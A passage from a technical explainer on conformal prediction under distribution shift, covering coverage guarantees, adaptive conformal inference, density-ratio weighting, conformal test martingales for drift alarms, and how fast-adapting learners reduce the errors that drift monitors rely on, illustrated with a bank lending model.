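k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

A new applicant's prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

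The three highest of the nine reference scores used earlier were 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. With α = 0.2, k is 8, so the threshold is 0.55. An applicant with probabilities of 0.5 for repaying on time, 0.46 for repaying late and 0.04 for default has scores of 0.5, 0.54 and 0.96, so the set contains "on time" and "late".

The proof of coverage is short. Suppose the reference loans and the new case are exchangeable. The frozen model saw none of them in training, so their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. Without ties, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is at most k, so

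P(set contains the true label) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example this is 8/10. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) also gives an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties.

The proof of the coverage guarantee assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. A worse model usually gives the reference loans higher scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets, but coverage stays the same. The guarantee is also an average over all applicants. If 70% of applicants are employees and 30% are self-employed, coverage of 95% for employees and 78% for the self-employed still averages about 90%.

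### Coverage losses under drift

The coverage guarantee needs exchangeable data and a fitting algorithm that treats its data points symmetrically, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. Drift breaks exchangeability, and learning from a stream in order can break the symmetry.

Tibshirani and colleagues measured the effect of a covariate shift on a model that predicts the noise of aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to change the distribution of two inputs. Average coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, but the prediction intervals stayed the same length because they all had one width, set using the model's errors on data from before the shift. An operator watching interval length would not have noticed the shift.

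Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, found far larger losses of coverage on eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July, and tested them on later ones. The table shows average coverage over 50 random seeds for seven tasks, against a target of 90%, and the change in predictive entropy, which comes from separate runs.

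| Task | Classes | Coverage before | Coverage after | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | −1.98 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | +0.47 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | +0.18 |
| Delivery terms | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | +0.36 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.03 |

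When Lee ran the same procedure on data from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points.

On the three worst tasks, the models became more confident and their prediction sets shrank while coverage collapsed. Lee attributes this to the models' heavy dependence on a single feature whose values had moved outside the training data. For two of the tasks, that feature was the sales document number, and the old and new numbers hardly overlapped. Standard tests for input shift did not help, because they raised alarms on all eight tasks, including the one that lost only 0.1 points.

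Coverage also depended on the random seed. On the shipping-point task, median coverage after the shift was 89.9% but the average was 72.7%, so most models kept their coverage while a few lost most of it. A bank that retrains every week could get either kind of model from nearly the same data.

### How an update breaks calibration

An update can invalidate the threshold even if the data don't change. One cause is leakage, in which the model trains on its own reference cases. Candès (2022) points out in lecture slides that errors are much smaller on training points than on new points, and that the difference is extreme for neural networks.

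Suppose the bank predicts how many weeks late a payment will be by averaging the delays of two past applicants from the same employer. Delays vary around each employer's true average with a Gaussian variance of 1. A past applicant's own delay makes up half of their prediction, so the error is (y₁ − y₂)/2, with variance 0.5. For a new applicant, the error is y₃ − (y₁ + y₂)/2, with variance 1.5. A 90% interval built from the past errors has a half-width of 1.645 × √0.5 = 1.16 weeks and covers only 66% of new applicants. With ten past applicants per employer, such an interval would cover 86%.

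The other cause is stale calibration, in which scores from an old version of the model set the threshold for a new one. In the earlier example with 1,000 loan applicants, an economic change caused more errors among the 200 less confident predictions. An update then raised the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.95 and from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing any predicted labels. The table assumes two possible labels and a coverage target of 90%.

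| Model | Threshold | Error rate | Average set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the change | 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Original, after the change | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Updated, old threshold | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 76% |
| Updated, new threshold | 0.8 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 92% |

The error rate rose by half without affecting coverage, because the prediction sets for the less confident applicants already contained both labels. Coverage then fell by 16 percentage points after an update that did not change the error rate. Recalibrating on new labelled cases restored coverage to 92%, although the model still misclassified 24% of applicants.

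*ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends freezing the model after every update and scoring a fresh reference set before deploying it. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives similar advice for AI agents. But by the time the bank's fresh loans have labels, the bank has updated the model at least 50 more times. It can instead run each new version on older loans kept out of training. This immediately removes the mismatch between versions, but those loans may no longer resemble current ones.

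Reusing a reference set can also reintroduce leakage. *Multimodal Learning on Low-Quality Data with Conformal Predictive Self-Calibration* (2026) recomputes all reference scores after each parameter update, so its threshold stays current. But those scores guide the next update, so the reference cases influence the model. This leakage matters less for that method because it uses the scores to improve training, not to guarantee coverage.

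*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) avoids both faults without setting any data aside. The bank would score each newly labelled loan before training on it, and store the version of the model that produced the score. To test a label for a new applicant, it would compare the applicant with each past loan, using the version that scored that loan. It would then compute the p-value and the prediction set from these comparisons in the usual way.

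The usual proof no longer applies, because the comparisons do not share a single score function. Cheng and colleagues prove that coverage on exchangeable data is still at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for α = 0.1, for any sequence of updates, including one that ruins the model. They also construct updates that bring coverage arbitrarily close to this bound. If successive versions come to rank cases in the same order, coverage approaches 1 − α, and it was very close to that in their test with linear regression.

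### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dispense with exchangeability by adjusting the level α as labels arrive. Let αₜ be the level for case t, and let errₜ be 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With a target of α = 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which enlarges the next sets. Each hit raises αₜ by 0.001.

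Adding up the first T updates gives

average of errₜ − α = (α₁ − α_end) / (γT)

where α_end is the level after T cases. The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every label, so it can't miss and αₜ rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

|average miscoverage − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

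With γ = 0.01, α₁ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.0091, so between 9.1% and 10.9% of the sets miss. After only 100 cases, the bound is 0.91, which is too loose to be useful. *When World Models Lie* (2026) restates the result with the condition that αₜ is not clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. In the election data, they ordered the counties from east to west by time zone. The fixed level lost coverage where the time zone changed, while the adaptive level kept coverage near 90% throughout. In the stock data, only the fixed level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

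Coverage is a poor drift signal because this guarantee holds for any model on any sequence of data. Even a method that predicted every possible label for 90% of applicants and no label for the other 10% would have 90% coverage.

Adaptive conformal inference can do almost exactly this. Suppose the economy changes so much that every new applicant's true label scores higher than all the reference loans. Starting from 0.1, αₜ drops below zero after twelve misses. The method soon settles into a cycle of nine sets that contain every label, followed by one that misses the true label. Coverage in each cycle is 90%, but none of the sets helps the bank decide whom to lend to.

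A larger step size γ tightens the bound but makes αₜ, and so the sets, more volatile, which the bound does not reflect. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) calls the method highly sensitive to γ and lists four successors that address the problem.

The method also needs each label before the next case, which the bank can't provide. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a bound for a related method that widens or narrows the interval directly and receives labels τ steps late:

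(b + τη) / (ηT)

Here b is the range of possible outcomes and η is the step size. The delay adds the term τ/T. If labels arrive a year late and loans are made at a steady rate for five years, that term alone is 0.2, twice the target miscoverage of 0.1.

### Set size and the path of αₜ

The equation for average miscoverage also shows that evidence of drift remains in αₜ. Suppose that after a change the method needs a level of 0.02 to reach 90% coverage. While αₜ falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the sets miss only (0.10 − 0.02)/0.01 = 8 more cases than the target allows. Over 10,000 cases, this lowers average coverage by 0.08 percentage points, too little to notice. But αₜ stays near 0.02 for as long as the change lasts, and the sets stay larger.

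This works only if the reference scores stay fixed. Gibbs and Candès advise re-estimating them regularly from recent data. The new, higher scores raise the threshold directly, so αₜ can return to about 0.1 even though the model is no better. Set size would still show the change. An operator who wants to use αₜ as a drift signal could run a second copy of the method with an old reference set, rescored by each new version of the model.

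Lee's experiments show that set size can reveal problems that coverage alone does not. Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 60.0 points for payment terms, 47.5 for shipping condition and 71.8 for sales group. But on the sales-group task, the prediction sets grew to include at least 340 of the 459 classes (74% to 89%). Quarterly retraining, tested with one seed, raised coverage by only 15.5, 18.9 and 2.2 points, respectively.

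Methods with the same coverage can also differ widely in usefulness. The method in *Score-Based Diffusion Priors for Adaptive Conformal Inference under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, 2026) kept coverage within one percentage point of the target on real data, with prediction sets 6% to 39% smaller than those of existing adaptive methods.

Some operators already monitor set size. Amazon Web Services describes a system that tracks average set size because it rises with drift. But it may not rise if the threshold is fixed. On Lee's three worst tasks the sets became smaller, and in the wing-section experiment the intervals stayed the same length. With a frozen model and a fixed threshold, set size depends only on the inputs, so, like predictive entropy, it cannot detect concept drift. Under adaptive conformal inference, set size also depends on recent labels, through αₜ.

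Coverage can reveal drift as long as nothing corrects the coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) keeps the rule for building sets fixed during each round. It adds up the coverage error over recent windows of different lengths and divides each total by the square root of the window's length. When the result passes a threshold, the method declares drift and recalibrates. For example, if 20 of the last 100 sets missed instead of the expected 10, the result is 10/√100 = 1. With independent cases and no drift, the result would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Such a detector needs labels, and it would have missed the economic change in the table above, when the error rate rose but coverage did not fall.

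### Weighting old cases

When only the mix of inputs has changed, the bank can restore coverage without new labels. Tibshirani and colleagues weight each reference score by the ratio

w(x) = new input density / old input density

If the self-employed share rises from 30% to 40%, the bank gives each self-employed reference loan a weight of 4/3 and each employed one a weight of 6/7. It assigns the new applicant's own weight to an imaginary score of infinity. It then divides all the weights by their sum and sets the threshold at the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α.

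In the wing-section experiment, weighting with the true ratio raised coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They weighted each input by p̂/(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the classifier's probability that the input is new. Coverage with these weights was 91.0%.

Unequal weights leave less usable data. A common estimate of the effective number of reference cases is

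(Σ w)² / Σ w²

When the self-employed share rises to 40%, reweighting the 1,000 reference loans to match gives an effective sample size of about 955. If the share rose to 90%, the effective sample size would be only 368, and the threshold would be much less certain.

The wing-section data had only five inputs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried weighting on the high-dimensional embeddings of four classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The ratio estimate failed silently for three of the four, and an operator without labels would not have seen how low coverage was. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage under a shift over time by 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 points for ShieldGemma.

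Weighting also assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed. If self-employed applicants now default more often, giving their old loans more weight only calibrates the prediction sets to outdated outcomes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted conformal scores to raise alarms instead of building prediction sets.

### When the model chooses its own data

The weights above assume that the new inputs do not depend on the training data. That assumption fails when a model helps decide which cases arrive next. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The training data come from one distribution, the trained model determines a new distribution of inputs, and the next case comes from it. The relation of inputs to labels stays the same.

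In their example, an engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the measurements and uses it to propose brighter proteins. The proposals tend to be proteins whose brightness the model overestimates, so its errors on them can be quite unlike its errors on the training data.

Fannjiang and colleagues restore coverage by giving each training example its own weight. For training example i, they work out the input distribution the model would have produced if trained on the other examples plus the new case with a candidate label. The weight is the density of example i under that distribution divided by its density under the original distribution. In general, this requires training a model for every combination of example and candidate label. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, n + 1 models are enough, where n is the number of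 training examples.

They tested the method on two fluorescent proteins and all 8,192 combinations of their differences, training on between 96 and 384 of these. They sampled new designs with probability proportional to

exp(λ × predicted brightness)

A higher λ gives designs with higher predicted brightness, but these designs tend to lie farther from the training data. The theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage at every λ, so coverage can't show when the designs are too far from that data. Fannjiang and colleagues instead propose choosing λ by comparing the predicted brightness with the size of the prediction sets.

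A simpler option is to keep a separate reference set that never influences the model. Once the model is fixed, the reference cases and the new ones are independent, and ordinary weighting works if the density ratio is known. A protein engineer often knows both densities because they chose how to sample the proteins. The bank knows its approval rule but not how the mix of applicants is changing, so it would have to estimate the ratio.

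Both versions also require that every kind of new case could have occurred in the old data. If the bank's model becomes stricter, the loans it still approves resemble some of the old ones, and the bank can give the other old loans a weight of zero. But if an updated model approves a group that earlier models always refused, the reference set contains no loans from that group, and reweighting can't make up for the missing loans.

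## Can conformal scores give an alarm with a bounded false-alarm rate?

Reweighting can fail without anyone noticing, so the bank still needs an alarm, which conformal p-values can provide. If old and new cases are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a long run of high or low values is evidence of a change.

It is hard to decide when a run is long enough. If the bank tests each week's scores at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Tests that treat evidence as winnings from a series of bets keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however often the bank checks the scores.

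### Testing by betting

A test martingale can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, before each new case, that the data have changed. Each bet multiplies the wealth by a nonnegative factor that depends on the new case. The gambler can use all earlier cases to choose a bet, but the bet must be fair, meaning that the factor averages 1 if nothing has changed. Without a change, the expected wealth after the next bet therefore equals the current wealth.

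Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α or at a deadline, whichever comes first. Because the bets are fair, the expected wealth stays at 1. If the gambler reaches 1/α with probability q, the expected wealth is at least q/α, so q can't exceed α. This holds for every deadline. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20.

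A conformal test martingale bets on conformal p-values. For these tests, let p be the share of reference scores below the new one, with ties broken at random, so that a high p means an unusually high score. A common bet multiplies wealth by

1 + η(p − 1/2)

where the gambler chooses η between −2 and 2 before seeing p. Without a change, p averages 1/2, so the bet is fair. A positive η wins when scores are high, and a negative η wins when they are low.

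Suppose η = 1 and the first four p-values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.95. The factors are 1.4, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.45, so wealth starts at 1 and becomes 1.4, 1.82, 1.46 and then 2.11. If every later score exceeds the whole reference set, each factor is about 1.5, and the alarm comes after six more cases. In practice, the gambler learns η from earlier p-values.

The gambler can bet on any score, but only one that uses the true label can reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

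### Test-time contamination

In the standard version, the monitor computes each new score's p-value and then adds the score to the reference set. This makes the p-values independent when the data are exchangeable. After a change, however, shifted scores accumulate in the reference set, so later shifted scores start to look normal. Shaer, Bar and colleagues call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (2026).

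Suppose the bank has 500 old scores, and every shifted score exceeds all of them. After m shifted scores, the next one exceeds the 500 old scores and, on average, half of the m shifted ones. Its expected rank is about

(500 + m/2) / (500 + m)

This value starts at about 1, then falls to 0.75 after 500 shifted scores and 0.55 after 4,500. The data are as unusual as before, but each new score now provides almost no evidence.

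With such a large shift, the gambler would reach a wealth of 20 within about eight cases if η = 1, long before contamination mattered. Small shifts are harder to detect. Let d be the amount by which a shift initially moves the average rank away from 1/2. After m shifted scores, this amount shrinks to e = dn/(n + m), where n is the number of scores from before the change. For small e, the best bet is about η = 12e, which raises the logarithm of wealth by about 6e² per case. The total over all later cases is only about 6nd². With n = 500 and d = 0.03, that is 2.7, but an alarm at a wealth of 20 requires ln 20 = 3.0. Even a gambler who always made the best bet would typically fall short, however long the shift lasted.

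Shaer and colleagues illustrated the effect with 100 reference scores, followed by 300 unshifted new scores and then 2,000 scores shifted by one standard deviation. The expected rank falls from 0.76 right after the change to 0.54 at the end. An earlier paper, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), simulated shifts near the start of deployment that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, and only a small fraction of the conformal test martingales detected them.

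### A fixed reference set

The obvious remedy, to stop adding new scores to the reference set, makes the bets unfair. A finite reference set never matches the true distribution exactly, and the gambler can learn to exploit the mismatch. With 100 reference scores, the average rank of new scores typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.03, even if nothing has changed. A gambler who bets on this difference gains about 0.0054 in log wealth per case and reaches a wealth of 20 after roughly 550 cases, so in this example a false alarm will eventually occur.

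Shaer and colleagues therefore charge the gambler a penalty for each bet. Apart from a constant that keeps the factor from becoming negative, wealth changes by

1 + η(p − 1/2) − |η|ε, with ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The penalty comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of reference scores below any value is within ε of the true probability. With 1,000 reference scores and δ = 0.1, ε is 0.039, so the gambler can expect to gain only if the average rank is above 0.539 or below 0.461. With 100 reference scores, the limits are 0.622 and 0.378. If the average rank is outside the limits, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability one.

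The false-alarm rate is bounded by α only if the reference set is accurate enough, which is true of a fraction 1 − δ of reference sets. Over all reference sets, the bound is α + (1 − α)δ. Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that this is 0.145 for the settings Shaer and colleagues used in their synthetic experiments, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. In Kuang and Xia's simulations with unchanged Gaussian data, the actual rate stayed below 0.05.

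In Shaer and colleagues' experiments, a fixed reference set without the penalty raised too many false alarms, even when the set was large. With the penalty, false alarms stayed below 5%, and the test detected Gaussian shifts of every size faster than the standard martingale did. They also monitored the entropy of a frozen Vision Transformer on heavily distorted ImageNet photographs. Their test was faster than the standard martingale with 500 or 4,000 reference images, but not with 100. With 100, it missed the subtlest group of distortions in 9 of 150 runs of 37,500 images each, compared with 4 for the standard martingale.

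### Changes after a long quiet period

A gambler who bets while nothing is changing slowly loses money. With 1,000 reference scores and the penalty above, constantly betting η = 0.1 would shrink wealth by a factor of about 30 million over 4,000 quiet cases. After a change, the gambler must win this back before the monitor can raise an alarm. Shaer and colleagues limit the loss by setting bets smaller than 0.1 to zero, but this makes the test slower to react.

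Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, instead divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each keeps its share in cash until its turn. The gambler who starts at case s receives

ln 2 · ( 1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2) )

These shares add up to 1, so the combined wealth still obeys Ville's inequality. The gambler who starts right after 4,000 quiet cases has 2.5 millionths of the initial wealth but has lost none of it. To reach a wealth of 20, this gambler needs to gain 15.9 in log wealth, compared with 20.2 for the gambler who always bet 0.1. After 8,000 quiet cases, the figures are 16.7 and 37.4.

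Each gambler also has to learn which bet to make. Liu and colleagues use a universal portfolio for this, which averages all constant bets, weighting each by how much it would have earned since the gambler started. The operator has to choose only α and δ.

For a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay of Shaer and colleagues' test was 24 cases when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 cases without a shift. With the later shift, the new test detected 90% of shifts within 72 cases, while Shaer and colleagues' test needed 245. On ImageNet, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the distortions, the median delay was 51 images for the new test and 245 for the older one.

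The standard martingale had a false-alarm rate of 10% in one ImageNet setting, twice the intended level. Those 150 runs used only ten random seeds, so a single unlucky seed might explain the result.

Even the new test takes longer to detect drift after a longer quiet period, with the added delay roughly proportional to the logarithm of the period's length. Liu and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this slowdown if its chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below α. Classical detectors such as CUSUM avoid it by controlling only the average time until a false alarm, so they will eventually raise one. A bank that can investigate one false alarm every few years may prefer this weaker guarantee.

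### Betting on exact rank probabilities

Kuang and Xia remove the penalty by calculating exactly how ranks behave when the same reference set is used repeatedly. The n reference scores divide the possible values into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, new score number t falls into a given gap with probability

(1 + N) / (n + t)

where N is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. With four reference scores, the first new score has a probability of 1/5 of falling into the top gap. If the first three all do, the probability for the fourth is (1 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 1/2, because the run suggests that the gap is wider than it seemed. The gambler earns money only by predicting better than these probabilities, so a mismatch in the reference set no longer creates unfair bets. The overall false-alarm rate stays below α.

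The advantage is largest with small reference sets. Kuang and Xia monitored the entropy of a frozen classifier on heavily distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how many images each test needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Reference images | Rank martingale | Growing reference set | Fixed set with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | More than 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
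| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 20 reference images and δ = 0.05, as used here, the penalty is 0.30, so the penalized test can gain on average only if the average rank exceeds 0.80. With 1,000 reference scores, the two tests differed much less. In nine Gaussian settings, the rank martingale needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the penalized test.

However, the rank martingale does not fully escape contamination. The new scores enter the counts N, so the expected gain from a constant shift shrinks by a factor of about (n + 1)/(n + t), much as it does with a growing reference set. Part of this loss is unavoidable. Kuang and Xia prove that new data, however plentiful, can't make up for having too few old data. For Gaussian scores that shift by μ standard deviations, any test that limits false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution has a detection probability of at most

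Φ(√n |μ| − 1.645)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With 20 reference scores and a shift of half a standard deviation, this is 72%, even if monitoring never stops.

All the bets so far depend on whether ranks are high or low on average, so they miss changes that cancel out, such as some applicants' entropy rising while others' falls. Kuang and Xia therefore also bet on |2p − 1| − 1/2, which is large when a score lies near either end of the reference set. When the scores' standard deviation rose by half but their mean stayed the same, this bet detected the change within 1,000 observations in nearly every run, while the tests based on average rank almost never did. The bank can split its initial wealth between the two bets and keep the same false-alarm guarantee.

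Tied scores can also cause false alarms. When every score was 0 or 1 with equal probability, the penalized test raised a false alarm in all 5,000 of Kuang and Xia's runs. The test ranks each new score by the fraction of reference scores less than or equal to it, so a 0 has a rank of 0.5 and a 1 has a rank of 1. These ranks average 0.75 instead of 0.5. Breaking ties at random solves this. This matters for language models because they often state the same few confidence values.

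### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

The tests above raise an alarm for any detectable change in the scores, even a harmless one. Suppose every self-employed loan has a higher score than every employed one, and the self-employed share rises from 30% to 40%. The average rank rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and a gambler who bets well could reach a wealth of 20 after about 200 loans. But the model may still predict each group's outcomes as well as before.

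WATCH, a monitoring system from Prinster and colleagues, reduces such alarms by running two martingales. The first uses only the inputs and measures how far each new one is from its nearest neighbours. When this martingale's wealth passes a threshold, WATCH begins to reweight the reference scores in the second, main martingale by an estimated density ratio, as in weighted conformal prediction. In the example, employed loans then make up 60% of the total weight. A new self-employed loan has an average rank of 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 and an employed one 0.3, so the overall average returns to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. If P(Y | X) has changed or the weights are wrong, the ranks can stay uneven and the main martingale can still grow.

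| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No change detected |
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

Two alarms could also mean that covariate shift and concept drift occurred together, or that WATCH estimated the weights badly. In a simulation by Prinster and colleagues, the main martingale raised an alarm when the weights were estimated by logistic regression, which could not separate the old inputs from the new ones. When a neural network estimated the weights, the same shift caused no alarm.

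In data from a survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues created a covariate shift that raised the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals above the 90% target. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm. In a test with brightened CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH raised an alarm only for the strongest of three shifts.

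They then measured how quickly several tests detected concept drift. The table gives each test's average delay, counted in cases, over 200 runs with a false-alarm limit of 1%. The test in the last column, from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, checks whether prediction sets miss the true label more often than before.

| Dataset | WATCH | Standard martingale | Miscoverage test |
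|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH's weights made no difference here because the inputs had not shifted. Both martingales were three to five times as fast as the miscoverage test, but they respond to any change in the scores. The miscoverage test, like other risk monitors that use confidence sequences, responds only when a chosen measure of harm gets worse.

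The input martingale and the weights need no labels, so the bank could detect a covariate shift and start adapting immediately. The main martingale needs the true label of every case because its score measures the prediction error. The bank would therefore have to wait a year or more to learn whether an input shift was harmless or concept drift had occurred.

WATCH's false-alarm guarantee also depends on conditions that may not hold. Once adaptation begins, WATCH fixes the reference set without adjusting for this. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then requires a reference set large enough to match the true score distribution. In a later correction, they added the condition that new cases may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. A bank that updates its lending model weekly could violate this condition, because the order in which a model sees its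 training data can affect which loans it grants next.

### Why the scoring function must stay fixed

All the fixed-reference tests assume the scoring function stays the same. Shaer and colleagues need this assumption to infer a change in the data from a change in the scores. Kuang and Xia require a scoring rule chosen before the reference data arrive, and Liu and colleagues list the fixed score as a limitation. If the model produces the scores, updating the model breaks this assumption.

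In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, an update halved the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.05 for 800 of them and from 0.4 to 0.2 for the rest. If the reference set still contains the old scores, 80% of new applicants now rank below all of them and the other 20% have a rank of 0.8, so the average rank is 0.16. If a gambler bets η = −1, their wealth passes 20 after about 14 applicants, even with the penalty. Ville's inequality does not bound the false-alarm rate here, because the update made the bets unfair even though the applicants had not changed.

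An update can also hide a real shift. If new applicants' uncertainty doubles and an update then halves it, their ranks look the same as before and the gambler earns nothing. Because of this signal suppression, the gambler's low wealth would wrongly suggest that no shift has occurred. A growing reference set has a similar problem because it mixes scores from different versions of the model. A martingale that bets on a forecaster's errors can also lose evidence if the forecaster adapts quickly.

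The bank could rescore its reference set after every weekly update and restart the gambler with a wealth of 1. But 52 separate tests at α = 0.05 would again give a 93% chance of a false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the alarm threshold for each week's test would have to rise from a wealth of 20 to 52/0.05 = 1,040, which requires 2.3 times as much log wealth. Each restart also discards the evidence from earlier weeks, so a slow drift may never produce an alarm. With test-time adaptation, which can change the model after every batch, the gambler would have only one batch to collect enough evidence.

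## Can a fast-adapting learner hide a change from a monitor that reads its errors?

A monitor that never restarts can also get too little evidence to detect a change, even if every label arrives immediately and it reads the model's actual errors. It needs the error rate to stay high for a while, and a model that learns quickly may bring the rate down too soon.

Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, using an adaptive random forest of ten decision trees. The trees vote on each case and then learn from its label. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector. When a detector signals a possible change, the forest starts training a replacement tree, which takes over when the detector confirms the change.

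A separate CUSUM, with tolerance δ and alarm threshold h, added up the forest's errors beyond the normal rate. In the main test, each case was a pair of random numbers, labeled by whether their sum exceeded zero. At the change, the cutoff jumped above zero, so the old rule got an extra share Δ of cases wrong.

If the forest did not adapt, the sum would grow by about Δ − δ per case, and the alarm would sound after about h/(Δ − δ) cases. With Δ = 0.33, δ = 0.01 and h = 50, that is about 156 cases. The forest recovered sooner, and the CUSUM detected the change in 0 of 100 streams.

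To find out what had removed the evidence, Minato and colleagues replayed the streams from the moment of the change with parts of the forest switched off. Continued learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess error, the first replacement tree for 0.71% and later replacements for 0.56%. Yet allowing the forest to replace just one tree, rather than none, cut the number of changes the CUSUM detected from 49 of 100 to 18.

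These figures are compatible because a frozen forest would keep making extra errors indefinitely. Over 4,000 cases it would make about 1,300 extra errors, and 0.71% of that is about nine. Nine errors can still determine whether a sum that peaks near 50 reaches the threshold.

### Why a larger change can be harder to detect

The next table compares two sizes of change at three thresholds. "Cases needed" assumes that the error rate stays high.

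| Threshold | Cases needed, jump of 0.33 | Detected | Cases needed, jump of 0.50 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 156 | 0% | 102 | 0% |
| 25 | 78 | 92% | 51 | 4% |
| 8 | 25 | Nearly all | 16 | Nearly all |

At a threshold of 25, misses rise from 8% to 96% as the jump gets larger. A bigger jump adds evidence faster, but the forest also corrects the error faster. The CUSUM's peak averaged about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, but only 19 for a jump of 0.50. Dividing these peaks by the growth per case suggests that the error lasted roughly 140 cases at a jump of 0.25 and 40 at 0.50.

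The forest's internal detectors help explain the difference. ADWIN needs a number of cases proportional to 1/Δ² to confirm a large change, while the CUSUM needs a number proportional to 1/Δ. For jumps of at least 0.10, doubling the jump cut the median time to the first replacement by a factor of about 3.4, but only halves the time the CUSUM needs. The forest also reacts as soon as any of its ten detectors does. At a jump of 0.33, it was on average at least eight times as fast as a single adaptive tree.

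Part of the result may be due to the test design. A jump of 0.50 moves the cutoff so far that more than 99% of the cases belong to one class, and a forest can easily learn to always predict that class. It might take longer to adapt to an equally large change to a more complicated rule, which would give the CUSUM more time to detect it.

Minato and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance of an alarm while the error is high. Suppose the error rate stays raised by Δ for W cases and then returns to normal. Let μ = Δ − δ, and let s₀ be the CUSUM's value just before the change. If h is above s₀ + μW, then

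P(alarm within W cases) ≤ W exp(−2(h − s₀ − μW)² / W)

Here μW is the average evidence the change adds, and the exponential accounts for chance variation around that average. With W = 40, μ = 0.49 and s₀ = 0, the average evidence is 19.6. At h = 50 the bound is nearly zero. It guarantees a miss rate of at least 95% only for thresholds above 31, so it gives no information at h = 25, where the CUSUM missed 96% of changes of about this size. The bound shows that such a monitor can fail, but it is too loose for choosing a threshold.

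### The price of a lower threshold

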